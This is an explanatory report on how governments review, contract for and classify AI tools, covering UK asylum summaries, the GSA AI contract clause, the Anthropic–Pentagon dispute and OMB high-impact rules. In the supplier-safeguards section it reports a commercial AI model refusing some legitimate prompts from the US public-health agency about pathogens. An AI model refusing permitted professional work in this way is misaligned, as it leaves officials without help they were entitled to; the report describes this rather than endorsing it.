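Supporters of human review argue that it keeps AI in an assisting role, because the official has the legal power to decide, can read the original documents and can ignore any AI summary. AI assistance should also be compared with unaided human work, which is often flawed. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) cites an estimate that 44% of denials of US food assistance are incorrect. In the UK, routine sampling in the year to October 2025 rated only 54% of asylum decisions satisfactory, by Tuckett's calculation. It put 6% in the lowest category, which mostly means a serious error and an outcome that is probably wrong. A summary that is sometimes faulty could still improve decisions if it helps a tired caseworker find the important facts.

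Critics reply that, given the same figures, caseworkers are a weak safety check. If a rule requires them to read everything, any mistake caused by a bad summary becomes the caseworker's failure to follow that rule, so junior staff can be blamed for errors while the department keeps the time savings.

Caseworkers' working conditions give this argument some support. Of 252 asylum caseworkers who answered Tuckett's survey in July 2025, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% said that senior managers prioritised quantity. Annual staff turnover was 42%, and people typically left after about 11 months, so many reviewers were still learning the job. Only six respondents had used the summary tool by then, so the survey shows the pressures caseworkers faced when the tool was introduced, not the tool's effects.

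Inspectors found evidence that caseworkers had also used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, even though the Home Office did not permit Copilot for this work. Each letter already had a human reviewer, the caseworker responsible for it, but this did not prevent the misuse. In those cases, the reviewer had chosen to use the tool.

Whether human review protects claimants depends mainly on how the agency uses the time the tool saves. If managers cut the time allowed per case by the 23 minutes saved, a caseworker who reads the full transcript will fall behind, and the duty to read it will mainly serve to assign blame. If they leave some of that time for checking, the duty can protect claimants. An agency can't count on both the full saving and a complete check of the transcript. Having a reviewer also doesn't settle a tool's legal status, such as whether it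 belongs in the US high-impact category.

### Notice and appeal

The person interviewed is usually best placed to spot an omission from an interview summary. UK asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they can't see the summary. They also don't learn that one exists. In April 2026, Norris said that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in August that claimants are "not specifically told AI has been used".

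In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, three barristers argue that parts of this practice are probably unlawful. EIN reports that they single out the failure to inform applicants. Open Rights Group adds that denying people the chance to correct an inaccurate summary could breach data protection law, and that the Home Office has not followed the government's AI Playbook. The published material includes no court ruling on these arguments, and the opinion is not neutral because it was written for one side. The practical case for telling applicants is strong even without these arguments, because a claimant or lawyer who does not know about a summary can't ask whether it misled anyone.

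Showing claimants the summary would take time that the tool was supposed to save. Many claimants would need an interpreter, and some would need a lawyer to explain which omissions matter. An easier option is to place the summary on the case file and disclose it with any refusal. This would come too late to prevent the initial refusal, but it would let somebody compare the summary with the transcript and the reasons for refusal on appeal.

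Appeals are also an incomplete check. They are slow. EIN reported in April 2025 that asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average. People bring them against refusals, so they reveal little about claims that the Home Office wrongly granted. Some people with good grounds never appeal. Those who do may win without anyone discovering that a summary contributed to the mistake, because a tribunal decides whether the claim succeeds on the evidence and does not need to trace how the official went wrong.

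Agencies can still learn from appeals if the results reach the people who made the decisions. Tuckett found that the Home Office had been unable to give its decision units data on appeal outcomes since it changed its casework system. One internal team reviews a limited number of refusals before they reach a tribunal. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. An agency would most want to compare these cases with their AI summaries, but it can do so only if it keeps each summary as the caseworker saw it.

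Tribunals are also starting to use AI. Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges have received training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, which can outline and summarise cases. Judges can also use it to check whether a decision deals with all the matters raised in evidence, which might help them spot omissions. But a judge might rely on a summary with the same gap as the one the caseworker used. An appeal is a much stronger check if at least one person in the process reads the original transcript.

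### What makes review effective

Reviewers need enough time to read at least the parts of the source that could change the outcome. An agency can measure how long this takes by timing staff who have no summary, as the Home Office did with its comparison group, and then plan workloads around that figure. If reviewers cannot read every file in full, the agency should say which ones they will, such as all those heading for refusal.

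Reviewers also need easy access to the source. Each claim in a summary should link to the passage it came from, so that reviewers can spot false statements quickly. To catch omissions, a reviewer could note the main facts from the transcript before opening the summary and then compare the two. That way, the summary can't influence which facts the reviewer considers important. This takes longer than reading the summary first, so it may suit a sample of cases better than every case.

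Reviewers need authority to overrule AI output in practice, not only in policy. They should be able to correct or discard a summary without a manager's permission, and the delay should not count against their targets. They should also be able to report a fault with one click in the tool itself, because emailing a separate inbox adds the kind of effort that discouraged corrections in the experiment with 2,784 people.

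Finally, the agency has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. User surveys can't measure this, because someone who never checks a summary will find nothing wrong with it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) evaluates the benefits and challenges of Redbox, an internal tool that summarises documents staff upload and answers questions about them, as well as staff attitudes to AI. Attitudes can show whether people want such a tool, but not whether they notice its mistakes. The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025, and the evaluation came out 18 months after it ended, too late to correct a review process that isn't working.

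An agency can test reviewers directly by planting known errors. It should use summaries of closed cases, so that no planted error can affect a real claimant, adding false statements to some and removing important facts from others. It should mix these with plenty of sound summaries, so that reviewers do not learn to expect a fault, and have reviewers work through the full set under normal time pressure.

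If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. If 9% of summaries are faulty before review, between about 0.8% and 2.8% would still be wrong afterward. The agency should report false statements and omissions separately, and it will need more than 50 planted errors of each type to tell whether a change to the tool or to workloads has improved the checking.

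## Supplier safeguards and contract terms

Reviewers' catch rate for one version of a model may not hold after the supplier changes it, and the supplier decides when to do so. The supplier also controls other guardrails that the agency relies on but may be unable to inspect. The agency can influence these guardrails mainly through its contract.

### Who controls which guardrail

The supplier trains the model, and that training largely determines how readily the model refuses requests. If the supplier also hosts the model, it may run its own filters on requests and replies. The supplier also writes the usage policy, which lists prohibited uses, and decides when to update or retire each version. The agency controls the system prompt, the documents the tool can search, its own filters and thresholds, access rules and human review.

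Versions of the same product can have different safeguards, so an agency should ask which ones apply to the version it is buying. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

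A supplier's safeguards can also be too strict for an agency's work. Public health staff, for example, can have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, which a model built for the general public may decline to discuss. An agency can't reliably fix this through its system prompt, because the supplier's training and filters still apply. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service.

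A usage policy is a promise by the customer, so its effectiveness depends on whether the supplier can detect violations. In the Defense Department's case, the court found that Anthropic's policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

### How an update can undo an agency's testing

An agency tests a model together with a system prompt, a set of documents and several filters. If the supplier then changes the model, the test results may no longer hold, even though the agency has changed nothing. Such an update is silent if the supplier makes it under the same product name without telling customers.

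An update can make a chatbot much less accurate on one topic without changing its average score. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 450 of 500 test questions correctly. An update corrects 30 errors but introduces 30 new ones, so accuracy stays at 90%. If all the new errors are among the 50 questions about housing support, and all the corrected ones were on other topics, accuracy on housing support has dropped by 60 percentage points.

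The agency will also have tuned other guardrails to the old model. It chose its filter thresholds from the old model's replies, and its reviewers learned where that model tended to go wrong. Some filters depend directly on a supplier's model. LionGuard 2's classifier, for example, works only with the embedding model it was trained on.

Agencies can reduce the risk by requesting a fixed version of a model instead of whichever is newest. But suppliers eventually retire fixed versions, and may still change the filters around them. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describes a recent retirement. On 30 September, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one dated version of Claude Sonnet on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tool to shut down on the same day. A customer using both would have had to rebuild its tests while testing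 a new model.

An announced change can make a tool worse too, as when StateChat's replacement for Claude came with older training data.

### What the GSA clause requires

GSA, which also negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, has written a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that addresses several of these problems. It took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own acquisition regulation that serves as policy while formal rulemaking follows. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

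According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent, document tool or similar product in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause does not normally cover a contractor's internal use, such as drafting its own invoices with a chatbot. It does cover case-management software if officials use the software's AI summary button on claimants' files.

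**Government data** covers both what officials enter and what the model produces. Under the June draft, as Holland & Knight (2026) describe it, the government owns this data and suppliers may not use it to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an LLM. In April 2025, the White House had already told agencies, in procurement memorandum M-25-22, to prohibit training commercial models on their non-public data without explicit consent. The October clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data when a contract ends and to document the deletion. As Zava notes, the clause explicitly includes fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes and caches. These can retain information from a file after the file is deleted.

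**Notice of changes.** The contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less accurate. Zava points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it only after the tool has got worse. If a contractor took 30 days to notice a problem and another seven to report it, a chatbot answering 300 questions a day, roughly GOV.UK Chat's early rate, would have given around 11,000 answers by then.

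The contractor must explain the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and any negative effects found. But a contractor that tests general performance may not notice that an update has made a model worse at one agency's task, so the notice doesn't replace the agency's own tests.

Before it retires or replaces a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency simultaneous access to the old and new versions for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. A contractor that resells another developer's model has a weaker duty. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new version once it becomes available. An agency that buys through a reseller may therefore have less time to test than one that buys directly.

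**Testing and suspension.** The government may run automated tests on the system as deployed for its users, which matters because a demonstration copy may lack the agency's system prompt, documents and filters. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, without first proving that the contractor broke a rule. That right is of little use to an agency whose staff can't do their work without the tool, so the agency needs to arrange a fallback in advance.

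The contractor must provide a summary of any steps that an agent performs and records, including which models handled a request, what sources the system retrieved and whether a human reviewer had access. The clause states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so it can help an investigator establish that an agent opened a file, but not why it did so.

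The main contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM handling government data under the contract. It must report a material violation within 72 hours and make best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and it remains responsible for implementing the clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives an example based on the March draft, in which a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs is responsible for the AI provider behind it. A company of that size has little power to change a large developer's terms.

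### What changed between drafts

GSA released the first draft of its proposed AI contract clause on 6 March 2026. The draft covered contractors' internal AI tools as well as the products they sold to the government, and suppliers objected that this was too broad. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued in August that the revised version was still too broad.

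The second draft, published on 17 June, focused on data in LLM systems. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the draft's narrower licence for the government and its protection of contractors' intellectual property, but wanted a phased start and further limits. GSA made several more changes after more than 75 comments over the summer.

| Subject | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|
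| Factual and neutral output | LLM "developed and monitored" under "unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Subcontractors | Duties depend on their role | Duties apply only if they handle government data |
| "Government usage context" | No definition | Defined by what records reveal about government work |

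The phrase "government usage context" determines what a supplier may learn from its customer. If a regulator's staff suddenly start asking the AI about one bank, a record of those requests could reveal an investigation, even without any documents. Suppliers need some usage records to bill customers and repair faults, so they want to know which ones the clause protects. An essay in Lawfare objected that the June draft used the phrase without defining it.

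At GSA's July hearing, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed testing whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether several records together could reveal this. The October definition is very similar to her test. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Tillipman calls the definition an improvement but says that much work remains.

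Suppliers also objected to duties based on who had built a model. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This objection is particularly strong for open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, because the developer may have no contract with the company that uses its model and may never see the government's data. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the possible exclusion of open-source AI was one of the main complaints from large technology companies.

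GSA accepted much of this argument. The October definition of a subcontractor covers only companies that handle government data, so a developer that only publishes a model probably falls outside it. Contractors also don't have to pass on foreign-control requirements for fully open models, whose code, training data and weights are all public. This exemption doesn't cover models with only public weights, which include most of the leading downloadable models.

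If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is now capped at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the clause could keep companies out of the government market.

### From "unbiased AI" to "reasonable efforts"

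The rule on factual output began with a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs.

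In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into procurement instructions in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies had to write the principles into new LLM contracts and update their procedures by 11 March 2026. They also had to obtain basic documents from suppliers, including the usage policy and a description of the model. Users had to have a way to report outputs that violated the principles.

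In its June draft, GSA went beyond collecting documents and required the contractor to ensure that the LLM followed the principles, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. This is hard to turn into an enforceable promise. Officials may disagree about whether a neutral answer to a contested question should present both sides or state where the evidence points, and the same model may answer differently when a user rewords the question. Tillipman told FedScoop that GSA's changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

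The October clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users ask for facts or analysis. The LLM must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The wording closely follows the order's truth-seeking principle. A single false answer would probably not breach the duty if the contractor can show that it trained and tested the model sensibly.

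GSA removed most references to the unbiased principles, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The contractor must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the government may test the model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but says this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political pressure than the earlier drafts, though officials could still use it to pressure a supplier.

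The America.gov chatbot's first answer about fraud in the 2020 election cited official assessments, so it seems consistent with a duty to prioritise accuracy. An official could still have called the answer ideological. The government can suspend a model at any time, and it would not have to show that the answer was ideological before doing so.

### May a supplier restrict lawful uses?

The March draft of the GSA clause would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. According to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA dropped the refusal rule and cut back the licence in June. The October clause overrides supplier terms that conflict with it, but a supplier's restriction on a particular use might not conflict with it.

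The draft appeared just after a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over the same issue. Anthropic had a two-year agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but not those two prohibitions.

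The department argued that the military, not a company, should decide how to use a tool it has bought. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had not raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The argument has some force, because the law already limits what the military may do and elected officials answer for its decisions. A company's restriction can also be hard to apply, because officers would have to work out, perhaps during an operation, whether a search counts as "mass surveillance" under the company's definition.

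Anthropic gave different reasons for its two restrictions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The department could test that claim. Anthropic argued for the surveillance restriction on the grounds that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Testing can't settle that disagreement, because it is about whether the law is an adequate limit. A contract term allowing any lawful use adds no protection where the law has a gap.

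Anthropic refused the department's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth said he would bar defense contractors from dealing with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company's products from defense systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

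In court, the government described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists the government's assurances, including that defense contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) explains that only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under one of them. The two courts reached opposite results.

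On 27 August, the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. It also found that the designation violated the law the department had relied on. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic had no access to the technology once it was deployed in a national security system. The department's remaining reason for the designation was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court found this hard to believe, partly because the department had kept pursuing a contract with the company after the designation. It also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

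The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that using Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

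Both cases concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Neither gives suppliers a right to sell to the government on their own terms, and an agency that dislikes a usage policy can buy from another supplier. That is much easier before the agency signs a contract than after thousands of staff depend on the model, so it should compare the policy with its planned uses before choosing.

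On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The panel had delayed the effect of its decision (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), but that delay does not by itself lift the designation, which the court had refused to pause in April. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

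## How US federal agencies sort uses by risk

A supplier's contract covers a product, so an agency must decide separately which uses of that product require testing, review and a right of appeal. US federal agencies do this under M-25-21, the April 2025 Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum that also required them to write generative AI policies. Under the memorandum, uses classed as "high-impact" must meet seven minimum practices. Other uses don't have to meet them, but privacy, security and discrimination law still apply.

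The Trump administration kept most of this scheme when it replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two versions; one of the two scholars worked on the 2024 one. The earlier memorandum had separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories, which the new one merged with little change in coverage. Both require an agency to meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. Both also list uses that agencies must presume to be risky, though the new list leaves out election infrastructure and many uses in education.

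### The decision procedure

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to jobs, housing, credit or critical government services. To apply this definition, an agency works through five steps:

1. **Check the scope.** The rules cover generative AI and simple statistical models alike. They do not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.
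2. **Check the presumed list.** It has 15 categories, including decisions on benefits, fraud detection, federal hiring and pay, risk assessments of asylum seekers, patient diagnosis, and translation that directly informs an agency decision.
3. **Apply the definition.** The agency asks whether the output is a principal basis for a decision and whether that decision has a significant effect. It has to ask this even about a use that is not on the list.
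4. **Document any exception.** If a use falls in a listed category but does not meet the definition, an "appropriate agency official" must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time.
5. **Publish it.** The agency releases a summary of each such determination and its justification, as far as the law allows.

The memorandum doesn't specify how senior the official in step 4 must be. It encourages agencies to give responsibility for AI risks to whoever is accountable for the results of the use, and that could be the manager who wants the tool. That manager knows the work best but also has the most to gain from avoiding the extra requirements.

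A tool that drafts press releases is easy to classify because nobody's rights depend on its output. A public chatbot is harder to classify because a wrong answer can discourage someone from applying even though the agency has made no decision. But the presumed list mentions the "ability to apply for" critical services, so an agency could argue for either classification. The classification of a tool that summarises case files depends almost entirely on whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision.

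### The seven minimum practices

| Practice | What the agency must do | How the wording limits the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | An agency without access to the model may test it by sending it queries |
| Impact assessment | Complete a written assessment before deployment and keep it up to date | The agency sets the schedule for updates |
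| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically, looking for harm and for changes | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who act on the output, using the specific system | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate"; an existing appeal route may be enough |
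| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and take account of what they say | "Where appropriate" |

The impact assessment is the most detailed of these. It must set out the AI's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process, so an agency buying a tool to summarise claims would need to know how well its officials work without one. It also covers the quality of the data, likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when the agency will reassess the system.

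Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must then review the assessment and point out concerns or gaps. The reviewer can't veto the deployment, but the comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, so the official will have been told about any problem the reviewer raised.

None of the seven practices expressly requires an agency to tell people that it used AI. A claimant could therefore have a right of appeal without knowing that there was a faulty AI summary to challenge. UK asylum seekers are in this position.

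### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. This applies to the AI function, so a benefits office could switch off the summary button and keep the rest of its case-management software.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. People must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the minimum practices "where practicable". The memorandum sets no maximum number of users or months, so a pilot can affect many people before anyone can show that it is too large or too long to qualify.

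A waiver excuses a particular use from one or more practices. The chief AI officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must renew the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers by the April deadline.

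An agency can take a use out of the high-impact category more easily than it can waive a single practice. A less senior official can decide that a use isn't high-impact, and that decision needs no yearly renewal and exempts the use from all seven practices at once. An agency that finds independent review inconvenient therefore has more reason to dispute the classification than to request a waiver.

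### What makes an output "a principal basis"

The memorandum does not define "principal basis", and two of its statements seem to conflict. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", but according to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision.

The two are compatible if the test is what the decision is actually based on. Suppose two offices use the same tool to summarise disability claims, and an official signs every decision in both. In the first, officials read the summary and open the file only if something looks odd. In the second, they read the file, record their findings, and then use the summary to check for anything they missed. The summary is probably a principal basis for decisions in the first office but not in the second.

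Some of the wording favours a broad reading. The definition refers to "a" principal basis, not "the", so a decision can have several. The presumed list includes "recommending disciplinary action" and preparing risk assessments about foreign nationals, and a person normally makes the final decision in both cases. These entries would cover very little if having a human decision-maker took a use out of the category.

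But the list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. Read literally, the presumption applies only after an agency has decided that its tool meets that test, which is the question the presumption was supposed to help answer. An agency could therefore conclude that its tool was never on the list and write no determination.

Sorelle Friedler, one of the two scholars who compared the memoranda, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether an output is a principal basis. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that she suggested a simpler test, whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be much easier to apply, but it could also cover a tool that corrects the grammar of a refusal letter. OMB's inventory instructions use an intermediate test, requiring agencies to list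 research AI that they use to "control or significantly influence" a decision about individuals. This test would include the summary in the first disability office and exclude the grammar tool.

### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, applied the phrase to recruitment in August 2026. The government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee*, and the target is 80. OPM believed agencies were avoiding AI partly because they assumed any use in hiring was high-impact.

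OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) classes four kinds of use as "generally not high-impact": drafting job materials, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analysing completed hiring in aggregate. The second, which is the most contentious, includes screening résumés and summarising candidates, even though "pre-employment screening" is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

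OPM accepts that human oversight doesn't by itself take a use out of the category. Its argument is that an official who independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the work has supplied the justification for the decision. The AI output is then no longer a principal basis. OPM calls this test "functional, not formal", and attaches conditions:

- The official reviews the whole application, not just the AI summary.
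- The official justifies the decision by reference to the application and would reach the same result from the source documents alone.
- If officials merely approve AI outputs, or record reasons that restate the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

OPM extends the same reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates, provided that an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers. The conditions are hard to meet in this case. If AI ranks 400 applicants and an official reads only the top 20 applications in full, the official's judgement may justify the choice among those 20, but the other 380 lost their chance because of scores that nobody checked. Checking all 400 scores at five minutes each would take about 33 hours.

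Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers OPM's memo generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he objects that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without counting as high-impact. He calls evaluating applicants the most striking example, since summaries and recommendations are likely to affect who gets the job. He also points out that agencies can still use a high-impact tool with the required safeguards, as the memo also acknowledges.

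OPM's reading fits the memorandum's text better than a rule that every influential tool is high-impact. Under the footnote, AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. The "significant effect" in the definition is the decision's effect on a person, not the AI's effect on the decision. Anex-Ries's objection is therefore partly to the definition itself. The Office of Management and Budget supports his concern elsewhere in M-25-21, where it recognises that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but that passage does not extend the high-impact category.

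It is hard to show that the official's review is independent. An agency normally classifies a tool from a description of how staff are supposed to use it. If it decides that the tool isn't high-impact, it no longer has to do the testing and monitoring that could show whether staff use it that way. OPM offers model wording under which an agency would reconsider its decision if an audit found that the review wasn't working, but agencies don't have to adopt it.

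One of OPM's conditions is also in some tension with independence. It calls for agencies to check the AI's accuracy by sampling, enough "to support the official's reliance" on it, but an official who relies on a summary is no longer deciding from the application alone. Planting errors in the summaries, as in a test of reviewers' catch rates, would reveal this reliance. If officials reject old applications because the summary leaves out a qualifying job, the summary is a principal basis for the decision, even if the written procedure requires independent review.

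Some agencies may not have the staff to read every application in full. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

### What agencies reported

Each agency lists its AI uses in a yearly inventory, and OMB combines the inventories into one file. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from that file in August 2026, lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Agencies rated 445 of them (12%) high-impact. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but agencies determined that they were not.

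| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

In 2024, about 16% of reported uses were in the Biden administration's two risk categories. In 2025, 12% were classed as high-impact. The mix of uses also changed between the two years, so the drop doesn't show how many risky uses agencies relabelled. FedScoop found that NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it started listing research projects. Without NASA, the high-impact share for 2025 would be about 14%.

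The totals also leave out much everyday use of generative AI. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising long reports, unless a use is high-impact. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The growth rate is also uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from 1,757 uses, while FedScoop's figure of nearly 70% implies a 2024 total of about 2,100.

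For each safeguard, the register has no answer for around 71% of the high-impact uses, but OMB required answers only for uses that were fully deployed, and many were still in development or on trial. Of the 128 high-impact uses with an answer about appeals, 16 had an established process, 78 had one in progress, and 34 were marked "not applicable". Of the 127 with an answer about testing, 45 had finished it and the rest had it in progress. Agencies first compiled these inventories before the April deadline, so an unfinished safeguard was not necessarily a violation at the time.

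Published entries rarely give outsiders enough detail to check a classification. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that descriptions are typically one sentence long and that agencies generally do not consult the public, despite the feedback requirement.

### Reclassification at Health and Human Services

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported more uses than any other agency but rated only two high-impact. It determined that another 13 uses, which were presumed high-impact, were not. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found that none of the four uses in the department's 2024 risk categories was rated high-impact in the new inventory.

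One of them extracts details from government notices about children separated from their parents and checks for missing required information. HHS called it safety-impacting in 2024 but now considers it "narrowly focused" on extracting data and not a principal basis for any decision with a significant effect.

That reasoning is plausible if staff read the original notice before acting. But if the tool wrongly marks a record as complete, staff may never ask for the missing information about a parent. M-25-21 describes this kind of risk, where an AI system's decision not to act goes unnoticed. Whether the output is a principal basis depends on what staff do with records the tool marks as complete, which the published explanation doesn't cover.

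A similar tool handles reports about the safety of children who have left the department's care. The 2024 version was supposed to recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 entry describes only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. Ranking is risky because a report placed at the bottom of a long queue may wait while a child is in danger. HHS therefore had a good reason to lower the rating if it removed the ranking from the tool, but if it removed only the description, the risk is the same as before.

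HHS also plans to have generative AI read essays by applicants for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". It did not even list this use as presumed high-impact. One reason may be that the new memorandum lists fewer education uses, but its definition of high-impact still covers access to education. If low-scoring essays are not read further, the AI score is a principal basis for rejecting those applicants.

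Anex-Ries questioned whether HHS's reading of the definition was faithful or "opportunistic", and said its justifications were only two sentences long. HHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions. An agency whose tools mostly do office work can correctly report few high-impact uses, but HHS would need to publish more about how staff use each output to make that case.

### Missed deadlines and changed labels

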